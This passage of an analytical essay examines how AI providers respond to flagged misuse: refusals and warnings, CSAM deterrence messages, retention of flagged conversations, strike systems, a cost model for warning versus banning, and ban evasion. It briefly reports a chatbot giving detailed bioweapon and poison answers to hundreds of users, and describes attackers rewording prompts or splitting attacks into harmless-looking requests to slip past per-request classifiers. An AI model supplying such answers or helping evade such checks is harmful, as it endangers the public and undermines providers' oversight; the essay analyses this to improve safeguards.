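Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Short of Suspension*, an experiment on Twitter. They found about 4,300 users who had posted hateful language and who followed someone Twitter had recently suspended. They picked some at random and sent each a tweet warning that they might be suspended too if they carried on. A single tweet reduced the share of hateful posts by up to 10% over the following week, and the most respectful wording may have worked somewhat better. The effect was clear only for that week. The warnings came from unknown accounts with about 100 followers. A warning from Twitter itself might have worked better, because Twitter could have carried out the threat.

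A warning can also come before the harm. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2022) tested a prompt that asked Twitter users to think again when they were about to post something offensive. Users randomly assigned to see the prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than those who never saw them. After a prompt, people dropped the tweet about 9% of the time, revised it about 22% of the time, and posted it unchanged more than two-thirds of the time.

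These effects are small and may not carry over to an AI service. Many people who post something offensive are angry or careless, and a reminder can calm them down, but a thief who wants a fake bank email already knows that fraud is against the rules. Success is also harder to recognise with an AI model. Toning down a tweet improves it, but a reworded request could come from a trainer who has explained her purpose or from a thief who has hidden his.

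Studies of AI refusals have mostly measured how people feel about them. *“As an AI language model, I cannot”* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared several styles of refusal and found that brief refusals that gave no reason were the most frustrating and the least useful. Participants generally liked refusals that steered them towards something the model could do. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Partial answers cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals, and the user's motive made little difference to the ratings.

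A more polite refusal is therefore a poor substitute for a partial answer. But neither study could show whether a better refusal makes anyone less likely to try again, and we can't tell from volunteers' ratings how a real attacker would use the extra information.

### Warnings for people who look for abuse material

Some warnings go to people who already know they are doing something wrong and may fear being caught. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users Attempting to Access ‘Barely Legal’ Pornography*, set up a fake website that appeared to offer legal pornography with very young-looking adults, because an experiment with actual abuse material would have been illegal. When 419 men tried to enter, the site showed some of them a warning and let others straight through. Among men who saw no warning, 73% tried to go on, compared with about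 half of those who read that the police could trace them or that the material might be illegal.

The fake site couldn't show whether the others gave up or looked elsewhere. Men curious about legal pornography also may not respond the same way as determined offenders.

A larger trial targeted actual searches for child abuse material. When people in Britain typed terms linked to child abuse into Pornhub, a large pornography site, it showed a warning instead of results, and often a chatbot that offered confidential help. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) found that searches for abuse material on the site fell during the trial. The warning appeared millions of times, but only 490 people clicked through to the help service's website, so it may have worked mainly as a deterrent. The trial had no randomly chosen control group, so other causes may explain part of the fall. Some people may also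 have moved to another site.

OpenAI adopted this approach for ChatGPT on November 16, 2026, according to its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The warnings explain the consequences and point people towards help. OpenAI also removes the flagged conversation and suspends the user for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available during that time. Repeat offenders face longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. The advisers included Joel Scanlan and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

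The design follows evidence from search terms on pornography sites, but people type much longer and more varied things into ChatGPT, so a check may confuse an offender with a social worker, a novelist or a victim. A child who tells ChatGPT about being abused should not get a warning about criminal penalties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance on how AI systems should respond when someone discloses abuse. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends that developers warn people who seek abuse material, but direct children to services that can help them get images of themselves taken down.

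Removing the conversation stops an offender from going back to the material, but it may also leave an innocent user to appeal from memory. OpenAI could avoid this by giving the user the date and a neutral description of the flagged message.

### What platforms, shops and banks tell people

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online services, requires online platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they remove or hide users' content, or suspend their accounts, because the content is illegal or breaks the platform's rules. The statement must set out what the platform did and for how long, the facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools, which law or contract term applies, and how the user can contest the decision.

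That covers everything the bank email trainer wanted to know. The law requires facts, not scores or thresholds, and the statement need only be as precise as is reasonably possible in the circumstances. Platforms also don't have to give a statement to people who spread deceptive commercial content in bulk, so a spammer can't demand to know how the platform caught him.

Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information that users supply. It fits refusals poorly, because a model that refuses to write an email hasn't removed anything the user stored. It fits the closure of an account that holds years of chats and files much better. Whether or not the article legally applies, AI providers could use its list as a template for account notices.

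Shops do almost the opposite when a card payment fails. The bank sends a code giving the reason, but Stripe's guide to these codes tells businesses not to pass on some of them. If someone has reported the card stolen, or Stripe suspects fraud, the customer should see only a general message that the payment failed. Criminals test stolen card numbers in bulk, and a detailed reply would help them find the cards that still work.

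Honest customers can put up with a vague card decline because they can phone their bank, which can confirm who they are and explain what went wrong. AI users have no independent party to ask, so a provider that wants its notices to be equally vague needs a reviewer who can explain more to users who appeal.

The law sometimes requires banks to stay silent. In the United States, a bank that files a confidential report of possible crime, called a suspicious activity report, may not tell anyone involved in the transaction about it. In Britain, bank staff who tip off a customer in a way that could harm an investigation face up to two years in prison. A suspect who has been warned could move the money, destroy records or leave the country.

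The bans protect reports and investigations. They don't forbid a bank to tell a customer that it has declined a payment or closed an account. But an employee who fears prosecution has good reason to explain nothing, so an innocent customer may lose her account without learning why. To limit this, Britain now requires banks to give 90 days' notice and a specific reason before they close an account, with exceptions for cases such as suspected serious crime. The rule applies to contracts made since late April 2026.

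### When silence is justified, and for how long

The laws against tipping off apply to banks and similar businesses. AI providers mostly decide for themselves what to keep quiet about, unless a court orders them not to disclose something.

A provider doesn't need to tell users about most flags that it only records. In the invented example of rare plotters, about 1,000 innocent people set off the check. If the flag doesn't change their answers or their accounts, alarming them with a notice would do more harm than good. The provider should state publicly that it runs such checks and that staff may read flagged chats, so that people can decide what to type.

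Silence is also justified when notifying the user could put someone in danger. If a man describes a plan to kill his former wife and the provider reports him to the police, telling him about the report might lead him to act sooner. The provider should not tell him until the police have had a chance to protect her.

The case for quietly tracing the bank email thief's other accounts is weaker but still reasonable. While it investigates, the provider can refuse his emails with the same notice anyone else would get, without mentioning the investigation. It also doesn't have to give him bad answers, which would mislead the trainer if the suspicion is wrong.

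How long a provider waits to tell the user should depend on what the delay protects. A week may be enough to trace a group of linked accounts, while a police investigation can take months. US courts can forbid a technology company to tell a user about a warrant for their data, and since 2017 Justice Department policy has generally limited prosecutors to asking for a year at most. A provider acting without a court order should set a much shorter limit and require a named member of staff to give a new reason for any extension. Otherwise the delay can easily become permanent, because nobody outside the company knows to ask about it.

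Once the provider no longer has a reason to stay silent, it should give the explanation it withheld to anyone whose account it restricted. If it paused the trainer's account for three days while it looked for accomplices, it should tell her that it suspected fraud, which message raised the suspicion, and that it found no violation. She may have told her clients that the service was broken.

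## What should be recorded, for how long, and who may read it?

The provider can explain the pause to the trainer only if it has kept her message and a note of what the reviewer found. The same record lets another reviewer consider her appeal, and in a more serious case it might help the police months later. But the record also preserves a private conversation, often one in which nobody broke a rule. The provider can ease this conflict by keeping the facts of each decision longer than the conversation.

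### What a usable record contains

Suppose the provider suspends the trainer's account in March because of the fake bank email. She appeals in May, after the provider has replaced its fraud check with a newer version. Each item in her record supports a different decision.

| Item | Entry in the trainer's record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 14:02 | The provider learns that the check malfunctioned that afternoon but can't find the flags it should reconsider |
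| Versions of the model and the check | Fraud check, version 7 | The new check passes her email, and the provider can't tell which other suspensions came from the old one |
| Score and threshold | 0.93 against 0.90 | The provider considers a threshold of 0.95 but can't count the flags this would remove |
| Content, or a pointer to it | Her request and the earlier conversation | The appeal reviewer can't check whether she had mentioned a staff exercise |
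| Action on the request | Refused | The provider can't tell whether a usable email went out, so it can't decide whether to warn the bank |
| Reviewer's reason | "Uploaded 4,000 private addresses" | The appeal reviewer doesn't learn that a colleague mistook a staff list for a list of victims |
| Appeal result | Reversed on 12 May | A new flag in June counts as a second offence, and the provider closes her account |

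The record also needs the code that the operator uses to identify the user, so that the flag doesn't count against the user's colleagues. If the record holds a pointer to the conversation (a reference to text stored elsewhere), most staff can work with the record without seeing the conversation, but the pointer becomes useless once somebody deletes the text.

Reviewers should also record the flags they dismiss. Otherwise the trainer's next harmless email may look like the first sign of trouble, and a new reviewer will read her conversations again.

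### How long the companies keep conversations

The large providers generally delete business customers' ordinary requests and replies within two months, but they differ more in what they do after a flag. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations much longer, with the same limits for businesses (*How long do you store my organization's data?*) and consumers (*How long do you store my data?*). OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which can contain requests, replies and the results of its classifiers. Google's *Abuse monitoring* covers developers who use the Gemini API, and separate rules cover its cloud customers. Microsoft's privacy documentation for the models it hosts gives no number of days, but a Microsoft employee's answer to a customer put the limit at 30 days (Singh, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*).

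| Service | Ordinary text | Flagged text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years; scores up to 7 years |
| Claude's consumer apps | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years; scores up to 7 years |
| Gemini API | 55 days | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | No abuse log | Up to 90 days |
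| Microsoft Foundry | Automated review stores nothing | A sample, for up to 30 days |

Anthropic's longer retention periods start when a classifier flags a conversation, before any person has found a violation. Its two retention pages list no shorter period for flags that a reviewer dismisses. The classifier's score can be kept for another five years after the text is deleted. A score without the text might help the provider recognise a pattern, but neither the user nor a reviewer can check whether the score was right.

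Thirty days is too short for some appeals. The Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain about a decision. If a provider offered the same period but deleted the text after 30 days, the trainer could still appeal in May, but nobody could read the disputed email. OpenAI's exception for preventing harm may let the company keep such text longer, but the exception has no upper limit.

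### Who may read flagged conversations

Microsoft describes its controls in the most detail. Its reviewers can open only conversations that the monitoring system has flagged or that belong to a suspicious pattern. They use secured computers, need a manager's approval each time, and look up individual requests by number, so they can't simply search for a person's name. For models hosted in the European Economic Area, the reviewers work there too. Reviewers at both Microsoft and Google can confirm or correct the classifier's decision under written guidelines.

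Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that only a small group of approved reviewers may read stored conversations from business customers of the company's most capable models, and that a log the reviewers can't alter records each access. A provider needs approvals like Microsoft's, which can stop an improper search, as well as a log that can expose one afterwards. Someone outside the review team has to read that log. OpenAI is less specific about its reviewers. It says they have limited access, work in secure systems and are bound by confidentiality rules.

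Large customers can often avoid human review. By default, Google exempts customers that have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement, and OpenAI and Microsoft let approved businesses opt out. Ordinary ChatGPT and Claude users can't negotiate such terms. The difference is partly justified because a provider knows who its corporate customers are and can hold them to a contract, but the exemption also covers anyone who steals an employee's login.

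### What a provider can't see without stored history

Under zero data retention, the provider agrees not to store a customer's requests and replies. Anthropic still keeps the classifier results, and OpenAI still keeps images that its classifier flags as possible CSAM. If the trainer's employer had this arrangement, the provider might still have her request's fraud score of 0.93 in May, but her employer would have to supply the email.

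The larger difficulty is that some attacks show up only across many requests. Stored scores might reveal an attacker who keeps rewording one prompt, because many versions would probably set off the check. They would reveal much less about a hacker who splits an attack into requests that each look like ordinary research, as in OpenAI's example in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

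OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out the rules for the API models the company considers most capable of hacking. Any customer can temporarily lose access once suspicious activity passes a threshold. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI may also stop a single suspicious request, sometimes partway through the reply, which partly makes up for its lack of stored history. A security engineer testing her own company's network may therefore lose answers she would have received if OpenAI had stored her history.

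### Leaving the evidence with the customer

Anthropic decided that checking requests one at a time wasn't enough for its most capable models, so from June 9, 2026, it required businesses using Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to let it keep their requests and replies for 30 days. Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's rule with Private Safety Processing, an alternative OpenAI offered in August.

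OpenAI's system looks for patterns across a customer's related requests while the text stays in storage that the customer controls. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, describes the steps. When a classifier flags an exchange or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the text and writes it to the customer's own cloud storage, where the customer must keep it for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index entry that points to the text, and its staff see only the type and severity of an alert. The customer receives the full alert and can show OpenAI the text in an appeal, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The rollout began on September 22.

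In September, Anthropic announced a similar compromise, which it designed with more than 100 customers, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Businesses can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen logins. Flags go to the customer's own staff for review. This suits law firms and banks because their staff may already have permission to read files that outsiders aren't allowed to see.

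Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that until the system is ready, eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero data retention in their own internal applications. This exception is in tension with Anthropic's argument that it needs stored history to detect the worst misuse. But internal applications carry less risk than an app open to strangers, and Anthropic can withdraw the exception.

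Google does something similar with a version of Gemini 4 Argon that is more permissive about cybersecurity. It stores the logs inside the customer's environment for up to 30 days and turns them into "anonymized shingles". Shingles are usually short, overlapping pieces of text that let software find near-copies without comparing whole documents. They should work well against an attacker who repeats a request with a few words changed, but less well against one who asks a different question each time.

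These arrangements depend on the customer's honesty. A bank has good reason to investigate signs that someone has stolen an employee's login, but a criminal using a company as a front would hold the only full copy of the evidence against him. OpenAI can still act on the alert category, and it screens customers before granting zero data retention. It also reserves the right, after written notice, to end the arrangement for a particular customer and model while it investigates a severe risk, and then to store and read whatever its classifiers flag.

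### Legal reasons to delete and to keep

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets a company keep only the personal data that a stated purpose requires, and only for as long as that purpose requires it. The law sets no number of days, so each provider has to justify its own. Hearing appeals is a good reason to keep the trainer's email for some months, but it is harder to justify keeping a score for five years after deleting the text it was based on.

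The GDPR also lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them. This would help the trainer prepare her appeal, but the thief might use it to get the score the notice left out. A provider can withhold some information to protect other people's rights, and national laws can add exceptions for criminal investigations. But a provider can't always refuse a request by calling its methods a trade secret. In February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check, the EU's highest court ruled that a company that wants to keep such information secret must show it to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The same reasoning could apply to an account ban that software imposes without human review.

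US law, however, requires providers to keep some data. A provider that reports CSAM to the national clearing house must preserve the report's contents for a year, a period that Congress raised from 90 days in 2024. Police can also ask a provider to preserve an account's data while they seek a warrant or other legal order. OpenAI then keeps whatever data it hasn't already deleted for up to 90 days, and for another 90 if the police renew the request.

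Preservation requests are rare. Anthropic received seven in the second half of 2025, covering 29 accounts. A provider needs a quick way to preserve data from particular accounts, but the possibility of a police request doesn't justify storing everyone's conversations.

Banks keep much more. A US bank that files a suspicious activity report must keep a copy and the supporting documents for five years. That period starts after the bank has judged the activity suspicious and filed the report, whereas Anthropic's two years can start with an automated flag. Banks must also keep many transaction records for five years even if they never file a report, but on an AI service that normally deletes text after 30 days, the flag may be the only reason a private conversation still exists.

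### The risk of keeping flagged conversations

A store of flagged conversations holds some of the most damaging things people have typed, including violent fantasies, accounts of abuse and scenes from crime novels. Outsiders may gain access to it. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database of more than a million log entries, including chat histories, open to the internet.

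A court can also override a provider's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a US judge in The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have erased, including chats that users had deleted, even though the case had nothing to do with misuse by those users. The duty to keep new data lasted until late September.

Deleting everything quickly would protect people from these risks, but it would also leave a wrongly banned user with no evidence and an auditor with nothing to examine. The provider can avoid most of this conflict by deleting the text behind dismissed flags sooner than the text behind upheld ones. In the invented example of rare plotters, the check flags about 1,009 people and reviewers uphold 28 of the flags. If the provider deleted the text behind the dismissed flags after 60 days, it would hold 28 conversations after that instead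 of 1,009. The delay leaves time to catch reviewers' mistakes, since about one of the dismissed flags belongs to a real plotter. The provider could also keep a small random sample of the dismissed conversations for longer, so that auditors can check the reviewers' work.

For upheld flags, providers should keep the text at least until the user can no longer appeal, which might be six months after the account action. Threats of violence justify a longer period. In the Tumbler Ridge case, eight months passed between the ban and the killings, so a provider that had deleted the conversations after six months would have had none to give the police. Anthropic's two-year limit is easier to defend for threats of violence than for a mistaken fraud flag.

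The provider can keep the rest of the record for longer than the text, but reviewers have to avoid copying long passages of the text into their reasons. A note that quotes the trainer's email at length would preserve what the provider meant to delete.

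## When should flags lead to a warning, a suspension or a ban?

When a check flags a request, the provider has seconds to respond, but it can usually take longer to decide what to do about the account. It should take that time because an account decision affects everything else the user does with the service. A security trainer who is wrongly refused a fake bank email has to write one email herself, but if the provider wrongly closes her account, she may lose years of saved work. Providers should therefore count violations that a reviewer has confirmed, not flags, and should usually warn users before banning them. A ban without a warning makes sense when the possible harm is grave and a reviewer has found good evidence of it.

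### How flags add up to an account decision

In its EU transparency report for 2024, OpenAI described software that tracks each account's violations and warns users that they may lose the account. If the misuse continues, OpenAI can cut off the user's access to one service or close the account. Human reviewers typically confirm the individual violations that could lead to closure.

Review matters because one innocent cause can set off a check many times. A trainer who writes a test email every week could collect about 50 flags in a year. If the provider treated each flag as separate evidence, she would look like a serious repeat offender. A reviewer who learns what her job is can explain all 50.

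Anthropic sets a lower bar for acting. Its *Usage Policy* says it may warn users, slow down or limit their access, suspend them or ban them if it suspects a violation, though running into a block doesn't by itself indicate one. Anthropic can also apply stricter filters to repeat violators, and it removes them after a period with few or no violations. This is a good step between a warning and a ban because it can end without an appeal. But stricter filters also produce more false flags, so if Anthropic counts flags as violations, a chemistry teacher could find it hard to get the filters removed.

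Google notifies users once it has confirmed a violation. After repeated violations, it may restrict their use of its AI products, their Google account, or both. For many people that account also holds their email and photos, so restricting it by mistake could harm them much more than losing access to a chatbot would.

Some violations lead to a ban without a warning. OpenAI closes accounts for egregious violations such as uploading CSAM, and it says it has zero tolerance for people who use its tools to help commit violence. It still reviews these cases, and aims to cut off access immediately once it has established an offence that warrants a ban. It investigates cases that suggest serious real-world harm more deeply, using structured criteria.

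It isn't always clear which violations belong in this group. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes banning users who try to make the model write sexual stories about children. Yet a user who asks ChatGPT for material that sexualises children may first get only the warning and 24-hour suspension described earlier. OpenAI doesn't explain how it decides between the two responses.

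None of the three companies publishes how many violations lead to a ban or how long an old violation counts. Social media companies disclose more. YouTube starts with a warning and removes a channel after three strikes in 90 days, according to *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), a paper on choosing penalties for abuse of social networks. Facebook also starts with a warning, restricts certain features from the second strike to the sixth, and then blocks people from posting for longer and longer periods.

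Providers could publish the steps from warning to ban, and how long strikes last, without revealing what sets off a check. An honest user with two strikes needs to know how careful to be. AI companies might object that a thief who knew the limit would stop just short of it and switch accounts, but he can already switch accounts after his first warning.

### A rule for choosing between a warning and a ban

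The choice depends on how likely the user is to be misusing the service, how much harm they could do, and how much a mistake would harm an innocent person. In an invented example, the probability of misuse is p, and the misuse would do 100 units of harm. A warning prevents 40% of that harm but does 1 unit of harm to an innocent user, mostly by worrying them. A ban prevents 80% but does 30 units of harm to an innocent user.

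If p is the probability that a flagged user is misusing the system, doing nothing has an expected harm of 100p. A warning reduces this to 60p but adds an expected harm of (1 − p) from warning an innocent user. A ban reduces it to 20p but adds 30(1 − p) from banning an innocent user.

| Expected cost (invented figures) | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | **1.0** | 10.0 | 60.0 |
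| Warn | 1.6 | **6.9** | 36.4 |
| Ban | 29.9 | 29.0 | **24.0** |

A warning beats doing nothing when 40p is greater than 1 − p, which means p is above about 2.4%. A ban prevents another 40p units of harm but does 29 more units of harm to an innocent user, so it beats a warning only when 40p is greater than 29(1 − p), which means p is above about 42%.

Suppose one in ten people who ask for a fake bank email is a thief. The rule then recommends a warning. If a reviewer sees that the user has uploaded 4,000 private addresses, he might raise his estimate that the user is a thief to 60%, and the rule recommends a ban. But if he opens the file and finds that every address belongs to the staff of one company, he might lower the estimate to 1% and do nothing. Reading for another minute would have prevented the trainer's mistaken suspension in March.

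The percentage of harm that each response prevents matters as much as p, and nobody has published good estimates of it for an AI service. If warnings prevented only 10% of the harm, because most offenders were professionals who ignored them, a ban would be the better choice when p was above 29%. If bans prevented only 50% of the harm, because banned users often came back, a ban would be the better choice only when p was above 74%.

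### When the possible harm is a catastrophe

If the harm at stake is 10,000 instead of 100, a warning is worthwhile when the chance that a flagged person is planning serious harm is above about 0.025%, and a ban when it is above about 0.7%. In the earlier example of rare plotters, about 0.9% of the 1,009 people flagged were planning serious harm, so the rule would ban all 1,009, including about 1,000 innocent people.

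The rule leads to this answer partly because it omits the option of investigating first. Banning everyone immediately does 48,000 units of expected harm, of which 30,000 falls on innocent users. If reviewers look first and the provider bans only the 28 people whose flags they uphold, the expected harm drops to about 26,600, even though the reviewers miss one of the plotters. Suspending all the flagged accounts for a day during the review would add only about 1,000, if the suspension did 1 unit of harm to each innocent user.

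If the harm is set above about 37,000, however, banning everyone is again the better choice, because the harm done by the one plotter whom the reviewers miss outweighs the harm of banning all the innocent users. A large enough figure would justify banning almost anyone on almost any suspicion, so the answer depends largely on the figure chosen for a catastrophe.

The Wall Street Journal reported on July 25, 2026, that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons and that it had given detailed, workable answers, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). Experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some answers "deadly accurate", according to Pearl's *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026). Pearl writes that OpenAI banned the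 users, but The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* says it suspended their accounts, so we can't tell whether any of them could return. Both report that OpenAI did not tell the authorities.

OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions concerned poisons. This matters for the choice of penalty because a poisoner usually threatens a few people, while an engineered germ could threaten millions. A provider that puts both in one category will either ban too many crime novelists or be too slow to ban someone growing a pathogen. The summaries also omit how many users had a harmless reason to ask, so we can't judge whether the bans were proportionate.

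The bans came too late to withhold the answers ChatGPT had already given. They could only prevent further help, such as advice on a step that had failed, so a ban after a full answer may prevent much less than the 80% in the example. According to The Decoder, executives had also told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. That concern is reasonable, but each dangerous request the model answers adds to the risk that the operator must then try to reduce by acting on the account.

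### Whose costs count?

The rule adds up harms to different people. A wrongly banned user may lose work and income, while the provider loses a subscription. Misuse that goes ahead mostly harms people who have no account. A company that considered only its own losses would probably ban too many users when it feared bad publicity and too few when victims were unlikely to trace the harm to it.

Victims have sometimes tried to make the company consider the harm to them. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would do so again. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before, when it first learned of the situation. A California judge then ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing in May, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported. OpenAI could ordinarily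 restore a suspended account whenever it chose, but restoring this one by mistake could have put her in danger.

The harm done by a mistaken ban also varies. It might be 5 instead of 30 for someone who uses a chatbot to plan dinners, but 300 for a developer whose business runs on the provider's model. In the developer's case, a ban would be better than a warning only if p was above 88%. Ignoring this difference would mean ruining some innocent people on evidence that barely justifies inconveniencing others, although it seems unfair to demand stronger evidence against people with more to lose, since a rich thief would get more chances than a poor one.

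Many people would also reject a rule that bans users at 42%, because most users just above that line are innocent. One could reply that banks and insurers turn customers away on weaker grounds, and that a ban is not a criminal conviction. That argument is convincing for a service that people can easily replace, but it weakens as people come to depend on a few AI companies for their work.

Providers can avoid part of this dispute by making bans less harmful to users. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, although it may restrict what they can take depending on the violation. By contrast, according to *Account Suspensions for Usage Violations* from Runway, which makes AI video tools, a suspended user whose appeal fails loses access to their work and has their plan canceled without a refund. If a data export halved the harm of a mistaken ban in the invented example, from 30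 to 15, a ban would be justified above 26% instead of 42%, so the provider could act sooner against dangerous users.

### What bans and strikes have done on platforms

Most of the evidence on bans comes from Reddit, which has public posts and has closed whole communities at once. In June 2015 it closed r/fatpeoplehate, a forum with thousands of active members, for harassment and hate speech. Members opened replacement forums, and Reddit quickly closed those too. *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (2018) found that the forum's users commented less after the ban and that more of them stopped commenting altogether. The researchers suggested this was partly because the users could neither rebuild their forum nor move together into an existing one. Those who stayed used less hate speech, but many others probably went to other sites, according to a review of the research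 in *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021).

In 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 more communities. *The Great Ban* (2024) tracked their core users and found that 15.6% left Reddit, while 13,963 stayed. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) compared changes over time with those in a comparison group, to separate the ban's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. Among users who stayed, average toxicity, a measure of how hostile their comments were, fell by 4.1%. But about 5% of users became much more toxic.

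For ordinary rudeness, a small average improvement in behavior may justify making a few users resentful. But the average is a poor guide to rare and serious harms, because a handful of people can do most of the damage. It would be a disaster if a ban calmed 95 people but drove five others to carry out their plans.

Users who leave can also become more extreme elsewhere. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) examined two communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. After the move, both had fewer active users, newcomers and posts. But users of the relocated r/The_Donald became more hostile towards the people they were fixated on, such as Democrats.

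These results apply only loosely to AI accounts, because Reddit closed a meeting place and let most members keep their accounts, whereas an AI provider takes a tool away from one person. A hate forum shrinks when newcomers can't find it, but someone who writes phishing emails doesn't need newcomers and may do just as well with another company's model. The more useful lesson is probably that Reddit's ban of r/fatpeoplehate worked partly because the company kept closing the forums that replaced it.

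The main reason to start with a warning is evidence that many people who break a rule don't do it again. In February 2023 Meta changed Facebook's penalties so that people with few strikes would get more explanation and fewer long bans on posting. Meta reported that nearly 80% of users with a low number of strikes did not break the rules again within 60 days. Since 2024 it has also let some first-time offenders clear a warning by completing a short course on the rule they broke.

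Meta's figure supports patience, but it doesn't show that the warnings worked. It has no comparison group, so some of these users might have stopped without a warning, and it excludes violations Meta didn't detect. Professional moderators interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) also had the impression that most people who break the rules are not repeat offenders. One pointed out that a single system of penalties suits neither those people nor someone already on a seventh account.

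Severe cases may need a different approach. *Who, Why, and How* (2026), a study of how people behave after moderators remove their posts, found that for the most serious violations, messages could stop people from participating but couldn't easily get them to follow the rules again. People who had posted harmful or illegal content resisted more when the messages were longer and more elaborate. A user who wants a pathogen recipe is probably even harder to persuade. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that no penalty works equally well for everyone, and cites this as support for gradual penalties that vary by user.

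Better evidence will be hard to get. Platforms have cut researchers' access to their data, and most existing datasets cover one or a few kinds of penalty on a single platform, according to *The Big Ban Theory* (2026). AI companies could run their own experiment by randomly giving some users a warning and others a short suspension for minor violations, then counting confirmed violations over the next few months. They couldn't ethically do this with suspected killers, so evidence about the most serious cases will remain the weakest.

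### What EU law requires for repeated misuse

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after warning them and only for a reasonable period. Content is manifestly illegal if a layperson can tell it is illegal without any real analysis. The law's preamble allows platforms to be stricter about serious crimes such as child sexual abuse.

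Before it suspends someone, the platform has to consider the number of violations, their share of everything the user posted, how serious they were and, where possible, what the user intended. The share can distinguish between users with the same number of flags. If the trainer sets off 50 flags in 5,000 requests, that is 1% of her activity, while a thief might set off 50 in 60. But he could lower his share by having a script send thousands of harmless requests, so a low share shouldn't clear anyone by itself.

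The article covers platforms that spread users' content to the public. It suits a shared chat or a public catalogue of chatbots much better than a private conversation, and it would not cover a single fake email to a bank's customers. In *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, Anthropic uses nearly the same wording and promises to warn people who frequently provide manifestly illegal content before suspending them.

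The law also requires platforms to explain their misuse policy in their terms, with examples and the length of suspensions. AI providers could do the same for private chats, which would fill most of the gaps in their published procedures. Their public figures need more detail too. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the company counts warnings as suspensions, so the suspension total doesn't show how many people lost access.

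### Returning under another account

A ban does little if the user can quickly open a new account. OpenAI may ban a user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, although it missed the second account in the Tumbler Ridge case. Anthropic forbids banned users from returning through a new or existing account, and forbids anyone else from giving them access.

To enforce such rules, a provider has to work out which accounts belong to the same person. It might compare payment cards, phone numbers, devices, network addresses or patterns of use. A determined offender can change many of these. Innocent people also often share them, as when a family has one laptop or thousands of students use the same university network.

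In another invented example, a provider bans 1,000 people, and 300 of them open new accounts on the same devices and continue the misuse. Their relatives and colleagues have 500 other accounts on those devices. If the provider finds all 800 accounts, only 37.5% belong to returning offenders, which is below the 42% at which a ban becomes better than a warning. A shared device therefore justifies reviewing an account but not closing it. If the account also sends the same kind of fake bank email as the banned one, it is much more likely to belong to a returning offender.

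Mistakes can also affect people through their employer. Anthropic acknowledges that an organisation can be on hold for unusual activity while a member's own account is in good standing, and it lets members ask for a review. gentic.news reported that roughly 110 users at an agricultural technology company all lost access to Claude on the same day without warning, but its article relies on a single unverified Reddit post. *Account banned with no warning, no explanation*, an equally unverified post on OpenAI's forum, describes an unexplained ban that apparently cut off the user's access to ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and their API organisation together.

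The provider should try to restrict only the person responsible for the misuse. Sometimes it has to cut off a whole organisation, for example when criminals have set it up as a front or someone has stolen an administrator's login. If an operator sends OpenAI a separate code for each end user, called a safety identifier, OpenAI can trace misuse to one user, and the others are less likely to lose access.

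Asking new users to prove their identity would make it harder for banned users to return, but would also burden people who have no documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. Providers could require proof only for the most dangerous capabilities. A banned scammer might then still get help with a fake email under a new name, but someone banned over a biological weapon would find it harder to regain access to the strongest biology model.

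### How payment firms limit, hold and close accounts

Payment firms have more choices than a warning or a ban. PayPal, for example, can limit an account so that its owner can't send or withdraw money until she supplies documents. It can also hold a balance for up to 180 days. Firms that process card payments for shops may keep a share of each sale as a reserve and pay it out only months later. A shop that sells $50,000 a month, with a 10% reserve held for six months, would have $30,000 withheld at any time.

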